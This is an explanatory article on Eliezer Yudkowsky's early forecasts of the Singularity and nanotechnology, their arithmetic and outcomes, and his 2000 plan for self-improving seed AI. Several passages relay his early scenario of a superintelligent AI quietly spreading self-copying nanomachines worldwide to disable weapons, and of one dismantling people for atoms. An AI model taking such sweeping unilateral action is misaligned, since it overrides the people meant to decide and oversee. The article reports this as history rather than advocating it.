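# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts of the singularity and nanotechnology, and whether they count against his later judgment

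## Who made the forecasts, and why they are still argued about

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), best known for arguing that machines much smarter than people would, by default, kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He once held nearly the opposite view. Between 1996 and 2001, from the age of seventeen to twenty-two, he wrote that humanity should build smarter-than-human AI as fast as it could, partly because molecular nanotechnology might destroy the world first. He predicted dates for the arrival of both technologies, several of them in or before 2010, but neither had arrived by then.

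On his personal site, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced up to the end of 2002 "completely obsolete". Other people still read it, mostly because of what he says now.

### The Extropians

Yudkowsky turned seventeen in September 1996. He never attended college, according to the science journalist Horgan's introduction to the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He taught himself, and found many of his first readers on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who expected technology to remove most of the limits on human life.

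The Extropians took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Their leading figure was Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles. They talked about life extension, space travel, freezing the dead for later revival and copying minds into computers, and most of them leaned libertarian. In a cover story, The Observer (1995) listed immortality, huge pectoral muscles, a cure for cellulite and the end of big government among their hopes.

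In *Sites* (1996), posted to the list on 18 November, Yudkowsky announced that he had put two essays on the web and recommended them to everyone on Earth, "in my humble opinion". One was a guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day. The other, "Staring Into The Singularity", was meant to emphasize how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human mind would be. It also proposed getting to the Singularity as fast as possible as an interim meaning of life.

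Ten days later he posted a letter, *Nanotechnology* (1996), to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. Several Extropians had talked about inviting this person to join them, but none had done it. Yudkowsky wrote that actually doing something was apparently a foreign concept to them, so he was doing it himself. He also told the stranger that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful than nanotechnology. His later plans showed the same impatience and still ranked intelligence above everything else.

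### Where the ideas came from

Yudkowsky took most of the basic picture from others. He got the idea of the Singularity from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) described the coming creation of minds greater than human ones as a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He predicted in the abstract that the means to create such minds would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. So Yudkowsky was following the example of the field's best-known author when he began publishing his own dates.

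Yudkowsky came across the idea in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*. Vinge wrote there of a point in history past which extrapolation fails and people need new models. The reasoning is that people forecast the future by imagining what people will do, and they can't do that for minds that outthink them. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled that he agreed at once, then thought that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He wrote his first essay, "Staring Into The Singularity", a few months after reading Vinge. By 1998, two years after writing it, he already thought he had got large chunks of it wrong.

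The second idea is older. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that people would eventually build a machine clever enough to raise its own intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises his argument that each round of improvement would let the machine find further improvements, and that it would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

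Whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps the AI find the next, as Yudkowsky explained to Horgan many years later. Suppose an AI makes an improvement to itself of size δ, which makes it clever enough to find another of size k × δ, then one of size k² × δ, and so on. If k stays above 1, every gain is larger than the last. With k at 1.5 and a first gain of 1 unit, ten rounds add up to about 113 units. If k is below 1, the gains shrink and their sum can never pass δ/(1 − k), which is twice the first gain when k is 0.5. Yudkowsky called this outcome a fizzle. He said that which of the two would happen is a fact about algorithms, and that nobody can settle it by studying the motives of the people who believe in one or the other.

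Vinge's idea differs from Good's, because a mind could be impossible to predict without improving itself at great speed. People also use "singularity" for a third idea, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that computing and other information technologies will keep improving exponentially and that this lets us predict roughly when the great change will come. He puts it at 2045. The *Singularity* entry on LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Yudkowsky's later blogging, distinguishes the three ideas and credits him with the distinction. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had stopped using the word because it had picked up too many incompatible meanings. In his early writing, he used it more narrowly to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, together with what follows from it.

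The danger in the story came from Eric Drexler, an American engineer. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that would build objects atom by atom. This is what "molecular nanotechnology" means here. It has little to do with the nanoscale coatings and particles that companies sell today, and nobody has built it. The book was standard reading among the Extropians, and *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* has it among ten titles that cover the basics of their thought. (The same list includes *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a book Yudkowsky says he grew up with.)

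Much of nanotechnology's appeal was that a machine able to place atoms at will could make almost any object cheaply. It might also repair bodies cell by cell. But the same machine could make weapons in enormous numbers, and machines able to copy themselves could accidentally escape control and convert whatever was around them into more copies. Yudkowsky wrote mostly about the danger of war. In an essay he was still revising in 1999, he called deliberate misuse a virtual certainty, and he thought the technology was powerful enough to destroy the planet.

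### From the plan to the institute

Yudkowsky concluded that the two technologies were in a race. On 1 January 2000 he made public a long document on how the right side might win it. The announcement, *SITE* (2000), gave 2010 as the target date, provided that work started soon. A target date is when a planner wants something done, which can be quite different from when he thinks it is most likely to happen. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) made this distinction, describing 2010 as the probable deadline for reaching the singularity ahead of more destructive technologies.

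Yudkowsky proposed to meet the deadline with a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level but can redesign itself, getting better at redesign each time. He thought AI was the best candidate for bringing about the Singularity and nanotechnology the most likely thing to wipe out the human race. He counted any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system as a failure, because it would permanently rule out a Singularity. He counted widespread war with billions of deaths as "probably" at least a partial failure. He also called for a nonprofit to pay for the work.

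Yudkowsky founded that nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, within seven months, in July 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then declared much of the plan obsolete, because he had come to think that a small private team could build the seed AI without first creating an industry around it. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology compiled from archived pages and filings, the institute began taking donations in April 2001 and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

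MIRI's purpose has changed since it was founded. In its own account of its history, MIRI says that its founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They could want this in good conscience because Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be moral. He had once been sure that such minds would be ethical and that this guaranteed his own survival. By September 1998 he had given up the second belief. He allowed that an ethical superintelligence might take people apart for their atoms because that was efficient, but wrote that this hardly affected his commitment to building one. He reasoned that humanity would die out sooner or later anyway, and might as well die giving birth to something greater.

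Yudkowsky changed course when he gave up the first belief as well. MIRI dates this to 2000–2003, when he realised that somebody would have to solve the problem of making a smarter-than-human AI share human values, now called the alignment problem. The institute moved most of its research onto it. The change was probably gradual, since he was already publishing on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that stay good for people, in the spring of 2001, while the institute still intended to build a smarter-than-human AI itself. The mission statement on its tax filings up to 2006 included both aims, and read "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

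The institute renamed itself MIRI in January 2013 because Singularity University had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations agreed that one of them should stop using the word "singularity". In its announcement, MIRI (2013) said its mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research, or anybody's, would succeed in time. Yudkowsky had set up the institute to speed the technology along, but from 2023 it put much of its effort into warning the public, and it now calls for a halt to all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

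### Why the old dates matter now

In the spring of 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on the blog LessWrong about what he called death with dignity. He had come to regard human extinction through AI as virtually certain, and he proposed that people working on the problem aim to fail honourably. The essay frightened readers, some of them more because of who had written it than because of any particular step in its reasoning. Yudkowsky had probably spent more time on the subject than anyone alive, and he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had done the most to bring it to attention. That June Ben Garfinkel set out the fullest case against relying on Yudkowsky, going back to his forecasts of 1999 and 2001. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) advised readers to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI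 risk for a long time.

Yudkowsky has become much better known since. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states their conclusion. The bookseller Tattered Cover (2025) lists it as a New York Times bestseller and one of The New Yorker's best books of the year.

In the argument over his past, *deference* means moving your own belief towards another person's because that person holds it, apart from the arguments they give. A reader defers to Yudkowsky if she can't judge his case but raises her estimate of the danger because he in particular is so worried, but not if she works through the case and finds it convincing. Nearly everyone defers on subjects they haven't studied, and it is often sensible.

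A person's *track record* is their past predictions whose outcomes are known. It is one of the few things an outsider can check when deciding whom to defer to. *Calibration* is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance, about ninety should happen. If only sixty do, she is overconfident, and anyone relying on her next 90% forecast should assume a lower probability.

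The dispute is about whether forecasts that Yudkowsky made at about twenty, and later disowned, should lower people's trust in his judgment of AI today, and if so by how much. Nobody involved claims that the early dates were right.

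## The dates he gave and how he derived them

Between 1996 and 2001 Yudkowsky gave at least half a dozen dates for future developments. Some were estimates of when a technology would arrive. Others were the year by which he wanted it finished, or the year it would arrive without his involvement. These are easy to confuse, so his wording and reasoning matter as much as the year.

### The arithmetic behind 2021

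The best-known date is 2021, from "Staring Into The Singularity", which Yudkowsky kept revising until at least May 2001, the date of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*. The essay opens by asking what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research, if computing speeds double every two years. Yudkowsky answers in a few lines, which Papworth (2005) copied onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. He starts from the trend that computing speed doubles every two years, then rewords it as every two years of work, and finally as every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them.

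For human researchers all of these come to the same thing. People's brains don't speed up from one decade to the next, so two years on the calendar always give about two years of thinking. An AI would be different because it would run on the chips it designs. Once the chips are twice as fast, it gets through two years of thinking in one calendar year. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to a finite total:

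2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs would think about a thousand times faster than at the start, and a day and a half of the four years would be left. After twenty, they would think a million times faster, with two minutes left. The infinitely many remaining doublings would all have to happen in those two minutes. Yudkowsky called the end of the series the Singularity.

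He wasn't the first to argue this way. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and calls it the "speed explosion". It is separate from Good's intelligence explosion, since computers could get faster without getting cleverer. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limit, so the speedup could still go very far.

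So far this gives a length of time but no date. For the date, Yudkowsky needed to know when AIs would reach human equivalence, and he worked that out from hardware. He took the speed of current computers, the current doubling time and an estimate of the raw processing power of the human brain, and wrote that "the numbers match in: 2021". If computers now perform C operations a second, the brain performs B, and speed doubles every T years, the wait is:

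T × log₂(B/C) years

It isn't clear what Yudkowsky expected to happen in 2021. Chalmers lists the date as a prediction of the singularity itself. That would put human-equivalent AI four years earlier, in about 2017, though this date is inferred and Yudkowsky didn't give it. But "the numbers match" sounds more like a reference to the year when computers catch up with the brain, in which case the singularity would follow four years later, in 2025.

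On either reading, the date depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's capacity. With a doubling time of two years, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 years. An error that size was easy to make, since Kurzweil's estimate ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. The doubling time was also uncertain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom put it at eighteen months and noted that it used to be two years. If computers had to become a thousand times faster to match the brain, they would need about twenty years with a two-year doubling time and fifteen with an eighteen-month one.

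Yudkowsky's argument reminded Papworth of a joke about Elvis impersonators. There had been 170 of them in 1957 and there were now at least 85,000, so by 2019 they would make up a third of the world's population. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because computing speed had been growing for a long time and did keep growing. Other parts of his argument are weaker than the assumption that this growth would continue.

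A computer with as much raw power as a brain still needs a program that makes it think, and the date of 2021 allows no time to write one. Chalmers made this objection in 2010. He considered software the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI, wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and concluded that extrapolating hardware was not a good guide. Yudkowsky came to agree, and his *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues against dating AI by computing power alone.

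The four-year countdown relies on a different premise, that the speed of research depends only on how fast the researchers think. Designing a faster chip also means building factories, running production lines and testing the chips, and a fast thinker still has to wait for these. If this work takes a fixed 0.4 years of the original two, the intervals become 2 years, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, never falling below 0.4. Ten doublings then take about seven years instead of four. Computing speed still ends up doubling about every five months, but the series no longer has an end. Even a modest amount of waiting therefore removes the Singularity in the sense Yudkowsky used in this passage.

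He also assumed that each doubling needs the same amount of thinking as the one before. If each needed twice as much, the extra work would cancel out the extra speed and the interval would stay at two years. The historical trend couldn't show whether he was right, because the number of people and the amount of money behind each doubling had changed.

Right after giving the date, Yudkowsky added that he wanted to beat it: "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

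### Nanotechnology "no later than 2010"

Yudkowsky gave his boldest date for nanotechnology in an essay he last updated in about 1999. Garfinkel quotes the passage at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky began with what laboratories could already do. Machines could produce any DNA sequence to order, and biologists knew how to turn DNA sequences into proteins. Atomic force probes, instruments with a tip fine enough to touch single atoms, could place an atom anywhere and had recently formed chemical bonds that way. He thought so little was missing that 100K of information from the future could specify a protein to build a device that would give people nanotechnology overnight.

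Yudkowsky also knew of a graph that pointed to a much later date. It plotted the smallest size at which people could manipulate materials, and the line reached the scale of atoms in about 2035. He cited it from memory because the web page had disappeared. He set the graph aside because it was drawn before the scanning tunnelling microscope and before IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. He thought Drexler was by then saying 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010".

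Yudkowsky took several things that made nanotechnology look possible as signs that it was close. The laboratory results were real, but they don't support his date. Pushing xenon atoms into the shape of three letters shows only that people can position atoms slowly and a few at a time. Drexler's machines would have to position billions of atoms, join them into working parts, and build more machines like themselves. The remark about information from the future has a similar problem. A short message may be able to hold the missing design, but the length of a design has very little to do with how long people need to find it, just as a one-page mathematical proof can take a century to find.

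Yudkowsky took the same attitude to the news in "The Plan to Singularity", where he remembered when nanotechnology was "a loony dream" and not something featured in *Time* and *Business Week*. Press coverage is weak evidence of progress toward Drexler's machines, because magazines and funders were already using the word "nanotechnology" for new materials and coatings, and money spent on those didn't necessarily bring the machines any closer.

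### Dates that assume nobody interferes

In the plan, Yudkowsky gave a more careful set of dates in what he called CRNS time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, without further intervention, and none of the other technologies on the list arrived first. The date for uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, therefore assumes that nobody has nanotechnology to do it with.

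| Technology | Yudkowsky's CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | Even odds by 2012, later moved to 2010 or earlier; 65% chance of 2007–2015; 95% chance of 2002–2020 |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that link brain and computer to raise intelligence | 2020 |
| Useful work from people whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 |
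| Uploading | 2040 |
| Ubiquitous uploading | 2060 |

Yudkowsky gave a range of probabilities only for nanotechnology. He started from a 1995 article in *Wired* that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015, then interpolated between experts' guesses and adjusted for developments since. He moved the midpoint up to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments, but the plan still left a real chance that nanotechnology would take until 2020. This is a good deal more cautious than the essay's "no later than 2010", which made 2010 the latest date he thought likely. He wrote the essay and the plan within about a year of each other, so it's hard to say how sure he was.

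He called the other numbers "just my numbers - best guesses" and left the explanation for a separate page that he might write someday. When someone on the Extropians list asked where the AI date came from, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Singularity?* that 2020 was how long AI researchers would need to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". He would have liked to have it done by 2005. So 2020 was his estimate for AI developed without him in charge, and he doesn't seem to have calculated it from anything.

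Yudkowsky used these dates to judge which technologies could be made to arrive before nanotechnology. If nobody intervened, he expected nanotechnology in 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading thirty years after nanotechnology. He thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, and that uploading was neither. Finishing AI by 2010 would mean doing twenty years' work in ten, and finishing by 2005 would mean doing it in five. He called this plausible, but he called getting uploading before nanotechnology basically impossible. Some people on the list would have preferred uploading because it would start from human minds. Yudkowsky told them in a post, *Re: >H: The next 100 months*, that technology would be able to destroy the planet or build an AI at least five years of "Internet time" before it could upload a person.

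The plan depended more on the order in which the technologies arrived than on any one date. If he had expected both technologies twenty years later, he would still have wanted AI first, though less urgently. If he had expected AI to arrive before nanotechnology anyway, he would have lost his main reason for rushing.

### Why nanotechnology meant war

Being late mattered so much because Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology could cause a catastrophe. In January 1999 he thought an accident or a single reckless person might be enough to cause one. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Major Technologies*, predicted that the first applications of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He expected that researchers at Zyvex, a company trying to build molecular machinery, or at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted Drexler's ideas, would "naively release the information". Someone would then turn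 the Earth into "grey goo", the usual name for runaway self-copying machines. He suggested that nanotechnology researchers work in groups of three, since pairs weren't safe enough, submit to the best available truth tests, and ideally do all their work on the Moon, next to a nuclear weapon.

Billy Brown, another member of the list, thought this was too gloomy. He answered that the people at Foresight took the danger seriously and had thought a good deal about how to avoid it. Yudkowsky's *Re: Major Technologies* (1999) preserves the exchange.

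By the time he published the plan a year later, Yudkowsky had come to think war was far more likely than grey goo, and far deadlier. He expected many powerful organisations to develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could while trying to keep it from everyone else. Those that succeeded would immediately use it for blackmail or attack. Individuals inside and outside these organisations would try to break into the systems or seize power. He thought most people on Earth would probably die, and that there was a significant chance humanity would go extinct.

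Yudkowsky did not find the decades without a nuclear war reassuring about nanotechnology, because he thought nuclear weapons had several built-in limitations that made war unlikely and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. He also expected nanotechnological weapons to come before anything that could protect people or make them wiser. A device that works inside a human body has to be much more sophisticated than one that only does damage in the open air, so he expected the medical uses, including those that might have made people more intelligent, to arrive too late to help.

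Yudkowsky thought the mere prospect of nanotechnology might set off an ordinary nuclear war. He thought such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone, and he gave Australia a good chance of surviving. He expected it to set civilisation back ten or fifty years, after which the survivors would face the same race again. He proposed storing knowledge about AI somewhere it could outlast the war, so that they might do better the second time.

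A rule in the plan helps explain his pessimism. He wrote that when dealing with a large group of people, you should assume at least one of them will do the thing you are worried about. The rule is sensible for designing a lock, but it is a bad way to estimate probabilities because it turns every possible catastrophe into an expected one. It also leaves out the people who would be trying to prevent the catastrophe, whom Brown had brought up.

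Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't describe how the disaster would unfold. He hadn't found an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take. He found it hard to imagine how he himself would react, after living with the idea since he was eleven. Yet he wrote that his projection of the future, if nobody intervened, "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons".

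### Deadlines and expectations

Yudkowsky often mentioned the year 2010 in his writing of this period, but not always with the same meaning. In the plan, 2010 is a target for the Singularity. He preferred 2005 because, on his own curve for nanotechnology, a project that finished in the year by which nanotechnology had even odds of arriving would have a 50% chance of being too late. On the original curve, nanotechnology had only about a 17% chance of arriving before 2007, if the leftover probability is split evenly between early and late arrival. He wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

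He called his method for making such choices navigation. For each action, the planner multiplies the probability of each possible future by its value and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20% and 45%. If a Singularity counts as +1, a war as −1 and everything else as zero, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes a Singularity less likely. A planner who thinks this way cares about how far he can shift the odds, and may not spend much time on the single most likely year. Yudkowsky added that he had never used the arithmetic, because getting the relative quantities right to within an order of magnitude was enough for him.

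Some time after founding the institute, he wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He wanted it to happen in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving this if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The institute hoped to finish in 2008 or so. He never received that much money, so the claim about 2005 cannot be checked.

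This is a fair defence of the dates in the plan, because Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted a Singularity in 2005, which is different from predicting one. But his target still depended on two forecasts. He chose the date because he expected nanotechnology in about 2010, and he thought it was worth attempting because he believed that people could build a self-improving AI within five or ten years. He could be wrong about both even if he never said when the Singularity would most likely come.

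In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel quotes Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate that the AI his own institute meant to build would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Transhumanity here means intelligence beyond the human level. The estimate is hard to read as a mere wish, because it gives a range and a most likely value, as an ordinary forecast does.

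That January, Jim Fehlinger remarked on the Extropians list that Yudkowsky's date kept getting closer. He remembered it moving from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, before he would have paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that Fehlinger shouldn't count on escaping the mortgage, because the range still went up to 2020. But he said 2025 now seemed "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could rely on the Singularity happening by then.

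The main reason Yudkowsky gave for the change was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers linked together. He had previously imagined the Singularity as the work of the whole human race, pooling its computers at some distant date. He also said that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science and commercial AI to a lesser extent.

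Another reason concerns the estimate of computing power behind the 2021 date. Neurons work at about 200 steps a second, while computer chips at the time already ran at hundreds of millions. To finish any task in reasonable time, the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. Yudkowsky argued that much of its computing power only makes up for this slowness, just as a spreadsheet would need a huge number of processors if each ran at 200 steps a second. A fast computer could do the same work one step after another with far less computing power in total. He therefore cut his estimate of the power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

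If this was the same estimate he had used for 2021, cutting B by a factor of 1,000 brings that date forward by twenty years, to 2001, assuming a doubling time of two years. Cutting it by 10,000 gives 1994. Either way, computers would already have been fast enough when he wrote the post. From then on he couldn't get a date from the hardware trend, and his expectation of 2008 or 2010 rested almost entirely on how soon he thought he could write the software.

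His last reason, which supports the defence he gave elsewhere, was that he had changed the question he asked himself. He used to ask how ridiculous it was to expect to collect Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he needed to do something to get it done before the Singularity. Somebody who asks that will pay more attention to the early dates in his range. So part of the move from 2025 to 2008 came from the new question, and his beliefs may have changed less than Fehlinger supposed. The new question can't explain the whole move, though, since Yudkowsky also wrote that 2025 was far beyond the date he expected.

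According to a later remark that readers attribute to Yudkowsky, he really expected the Singularity between about 2008 and 2015, and he got the range of 2005 to 2020 by widening that guess at both ends until he thought any date beyond it was improbable. If so, he used a common method that usually isn't a good one, because the starting guess still influences how far out the dates are moved.

### What happened

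Some of the dates are still open, but most have passed.

| Written | What Yudkowsky expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1996, revised to 2001 | Computing power matches the brain, or the Singularity arrives, in 2021 | No Singularity in 2021, nor in 2025 |
| January 1999 | Singularity or extinction by 2025; 2005 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest | 2025 has passed; the outer limit is open |
| About 1999 | Nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Did not arrive |
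| 2000 | 95% chance of nanotechnology in 2002–2020 | Did not arrive |
| 2000 | AI in 2020, if he did nothing | Did not arrive in 2020 |
| 2000 | Uploading in 2040 | Open |
| 2001 | AI beyond human level in 2005–2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Did not arrive |

The 2021 date failed even though the part about hardware held up quite well. On Kurzweil's estimate, the ten fastest supercomputers had about as much raw computing power as the brain by 2008. People used them to simulate weather and nuclear explosions, and no intelligence resulted from the added power.

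Nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's worst miss. In 2009, a year before his date for it, Slashdot's *Real Nanotechnology Getting Closer, Says Drexler* reported on a 198-page roadmap for the field and on four of its pioneers. Drexler said progress was accelerating. The recent advances listed were artificial tissue, sheets of nanoparticles and very thin diamond rods, and the scientists behind the roadmap hoped for better solar cells, memory chips and cancer treatments. These are all materials or products, not machines that build things atom by atom, and nobody has built such a machine since.

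Yudkowsky's numbers implied at most a 5% chance that nanotechnology would fail to arrive between 2002 and 2020. Even a well-calibrated forecaster has some misses like this, so it can't prove by itself that he was overconfident. The size of the miss is harder to excuse, because nanotechnology still doesn't look close in 2026. If it had appeared in 2022, people could fairly have called the forecast unlucky.

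CRNS dates assume that progress continues at the current rate, and if it didn't, the forecast arguably never got a proper test. Josh Hall, who wrote *Nanofuture*, believed that nanotechnology researchers, like AI researchers before them, had drifted away from their field's central idea, which for nanotechnology was productive machinery built to atomic precision. So the work that Yudkowsky was extrapolating may have slowed down, or much of it may never have been aimed at Drexler's machines. But he moved his date forward because of that work and the money going into it. If he misjudged what the money was for, he made a mistake about nanotechnology, and the assumption of steady progress doesn't excuse it. CRNS dates also assume that neither uploading nor a Singularity comes first, and neither did.

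His 2020 date for AI was wrong, but AI has advanced so fast since then that the date may turn out to be off by only years, while his date for nanotechnology could be off by many decades. He also seems to have had the order wrong. He expected nanotechnology ten years before AI, which made his plan so urgent, but AI is now a large industry and molecular nanotechnology is still a proposal.

Yudkowsky's January 1999 post also makes several smaller predictions about the "major storm" he expected within fifteen years. He thought the next big thing after the computer would be collaborative filtering, in which software recommends things to people based on what similar people liked, and that it would put real strain on society. Recommendation software did become very important, and many people would say it has strained society, so he deserves some credit. He also expected people to alter their own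 brains to remove the natural limits on mental energy. He predicted that this would cause religious riots, that most governments would ban it, and that there was a substantial chance the technical community would secede from the United States. None of this had happened by 2014.

In the same post he wrote that it should all be over, one way or the other, by 2025, with 2005 as the minimum and 2040 as the maximum. Events haven't yet refuted that range. His forecast got worse over the next two years, while he was working on the problem nearly full time. By the end of them he had narrowed the range to 2005 to 2020 and was telling Fehlinger to rely on the Singularity having happened by 2025.

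## The plan for a small team to build self-improving AI

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, and the war it would bring, about ten years before AI. In "The Plan to Singularity" he therefore aimed to speed AI up and finish it by 2010. He had already given this reason in December 1998, when Billy Brown asked him on the Extropians list why anyone should build a seed AI and he replied, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists" (Yudkowsky, 1998).

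Finishing first would not by itself stop other people from building nanotechnological weapons a few years later, but Yudkowsky expected the AI to stop them. Once it was smarter than people, it would develop its own nanotechnology in a couple of days, using a microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine in the institute's basement. Its machines would quietly copy themselves around the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and could be "totally off base" about the equipment. But the plan needed something like this, because an AI that could not prevent the war would not have solved his problem.

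### From programming tools to a mind

Yudkowsky planned backward from the seed AI he wanted to build. He had described it in a long document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", which was about half complete when he posted it to the Extropians list in September 1998. The following June, Emlyn O'Regan asked whether he had started building it. Yudkowsky answered that he had been thinking about it a lot, but first had to make sure there was an Internet capable of running it and a community of programmers capable of writing it. Later that month he was working on a route from the software industry of the time to his seed AI. He told the list that a Singularitarian, his word for someone working to bring the Singularity about, sees goals where a futurist sees possibilities.

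In the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He took the World Wide Web as his model. Small groups had written its basic standards, and then a whole industry had quickly filled it with content. He wanted volunteers to help write the AI's core program as open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, while companies built products on it.

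Yudkowsky needed the AI to be useful to companies long before it was intelligent, so he chose a modest first job for it, helping programmers. People have a visual cortex for seeing but no "codic cortex" for reading code, and he compared a programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI built around code could catch mistakes that people miss. He put information technology at half of capital spending in the United States, so anything that made software cheaper to write would find buyers. The job also suited his real purpose of building self-improving AI, since learning to understand programs would bring the AI closer to understanding itself.

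Two pieces of software would start the industry. One was a programming language called Flare, which would store both programs and data in XML, a text format made of nested, labelled parts. Anyone can add a label without breaking what is already there, so a programmer or an AI could attach a note to any part of a Flare program that other programs could read and act on. Yudkowsky called such a language "annotative" and thought it closer to the way people think.

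The other piece was Aicore, a general framework for reasoning. Programmers would extend it with "domdules", short for domain modules, each covering one subject. A domdule would let the AI represent its subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent designs that achieve the goal. One of his examples was a company's cash flow. The AI might hold a record of payments, notice that one customer pays later every month, see that this could leave the company short of money, and devise a better billing schedule. The programmer would write only the cash-flow domdule, and Aicore would supply the reasoning.

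From there the plan went through about a dozen stages. The first releases would be a cut-down Flare and a first Aicore that could not change its own design. Later versions would merge the two, and AIs around the world would share the tricks they had learned. The important stage was a "self-optimizing compiler", an idea he credited to another Singularitarian, Dan Clemmensen. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Once the AI could read and write both kinds of code equally well, it could rewrite any program, including its own, to run faster.

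Yudkowsky didn't think this would be enough for a Singularity. He expected the AI to end up superbly optimised, perhaps with a few new tricks, but still unable to do scientific research. He also worried that programs sharing their improvements might find all the easy ones in two days and then nothing more. A further project, Elisson, was supposed to turn the program into a mind. "We will add the spark of creativity," he wrote. The programmers would explain every part of the design to the AI, give it the goal of thinking better, and try to reproduce every useful detail of human thought. This describes what Elisson should be able to do, but not how to make it do so. The earlier stages, which he described in far more detail, were mostly ordinary software engineering.

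Yudkowsky thought there was very little chance that the AI would get stuck at about the human level. His evidence was that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so a small gain in intelligence around that level should bring a sharp jump in programming ability. The comparison can't be tested, because Neanderthals had no computers. Even if it is fair, it shows only that some such gain once mattered a great deal, not that an AI at the human level could find the next one quickly.

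### People, money and time

Yudkowsky expected to start with one or two full-time developers. His best guess was that the institute needed about $100,000 to begin, and $300,000 in all to be sure of lasting three years. That would pay for one programmer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky to work on Aicore. With only $30,000, they could launch the project and hope for grants. If they had no money, he knew of at least three people who might volunteer part-time. With a major sponsor or successful grant applications, the staff would grow to a couple of dozen, including publicists and a few researchers. He thought a group that size could probably reach the Singularity eventually, though perhaps not by 2010.

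He tied the institute's growth to money and gave no dates for it:

| Funding | What the institute could do |
|---|---|
| $1,000–$12,000 | Exist as a legal nonprofit and apply for grants |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | Run Flare and Aicore with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Employ development teams and professional writers, hold conventions, perhaps begin a minimal Elisson |
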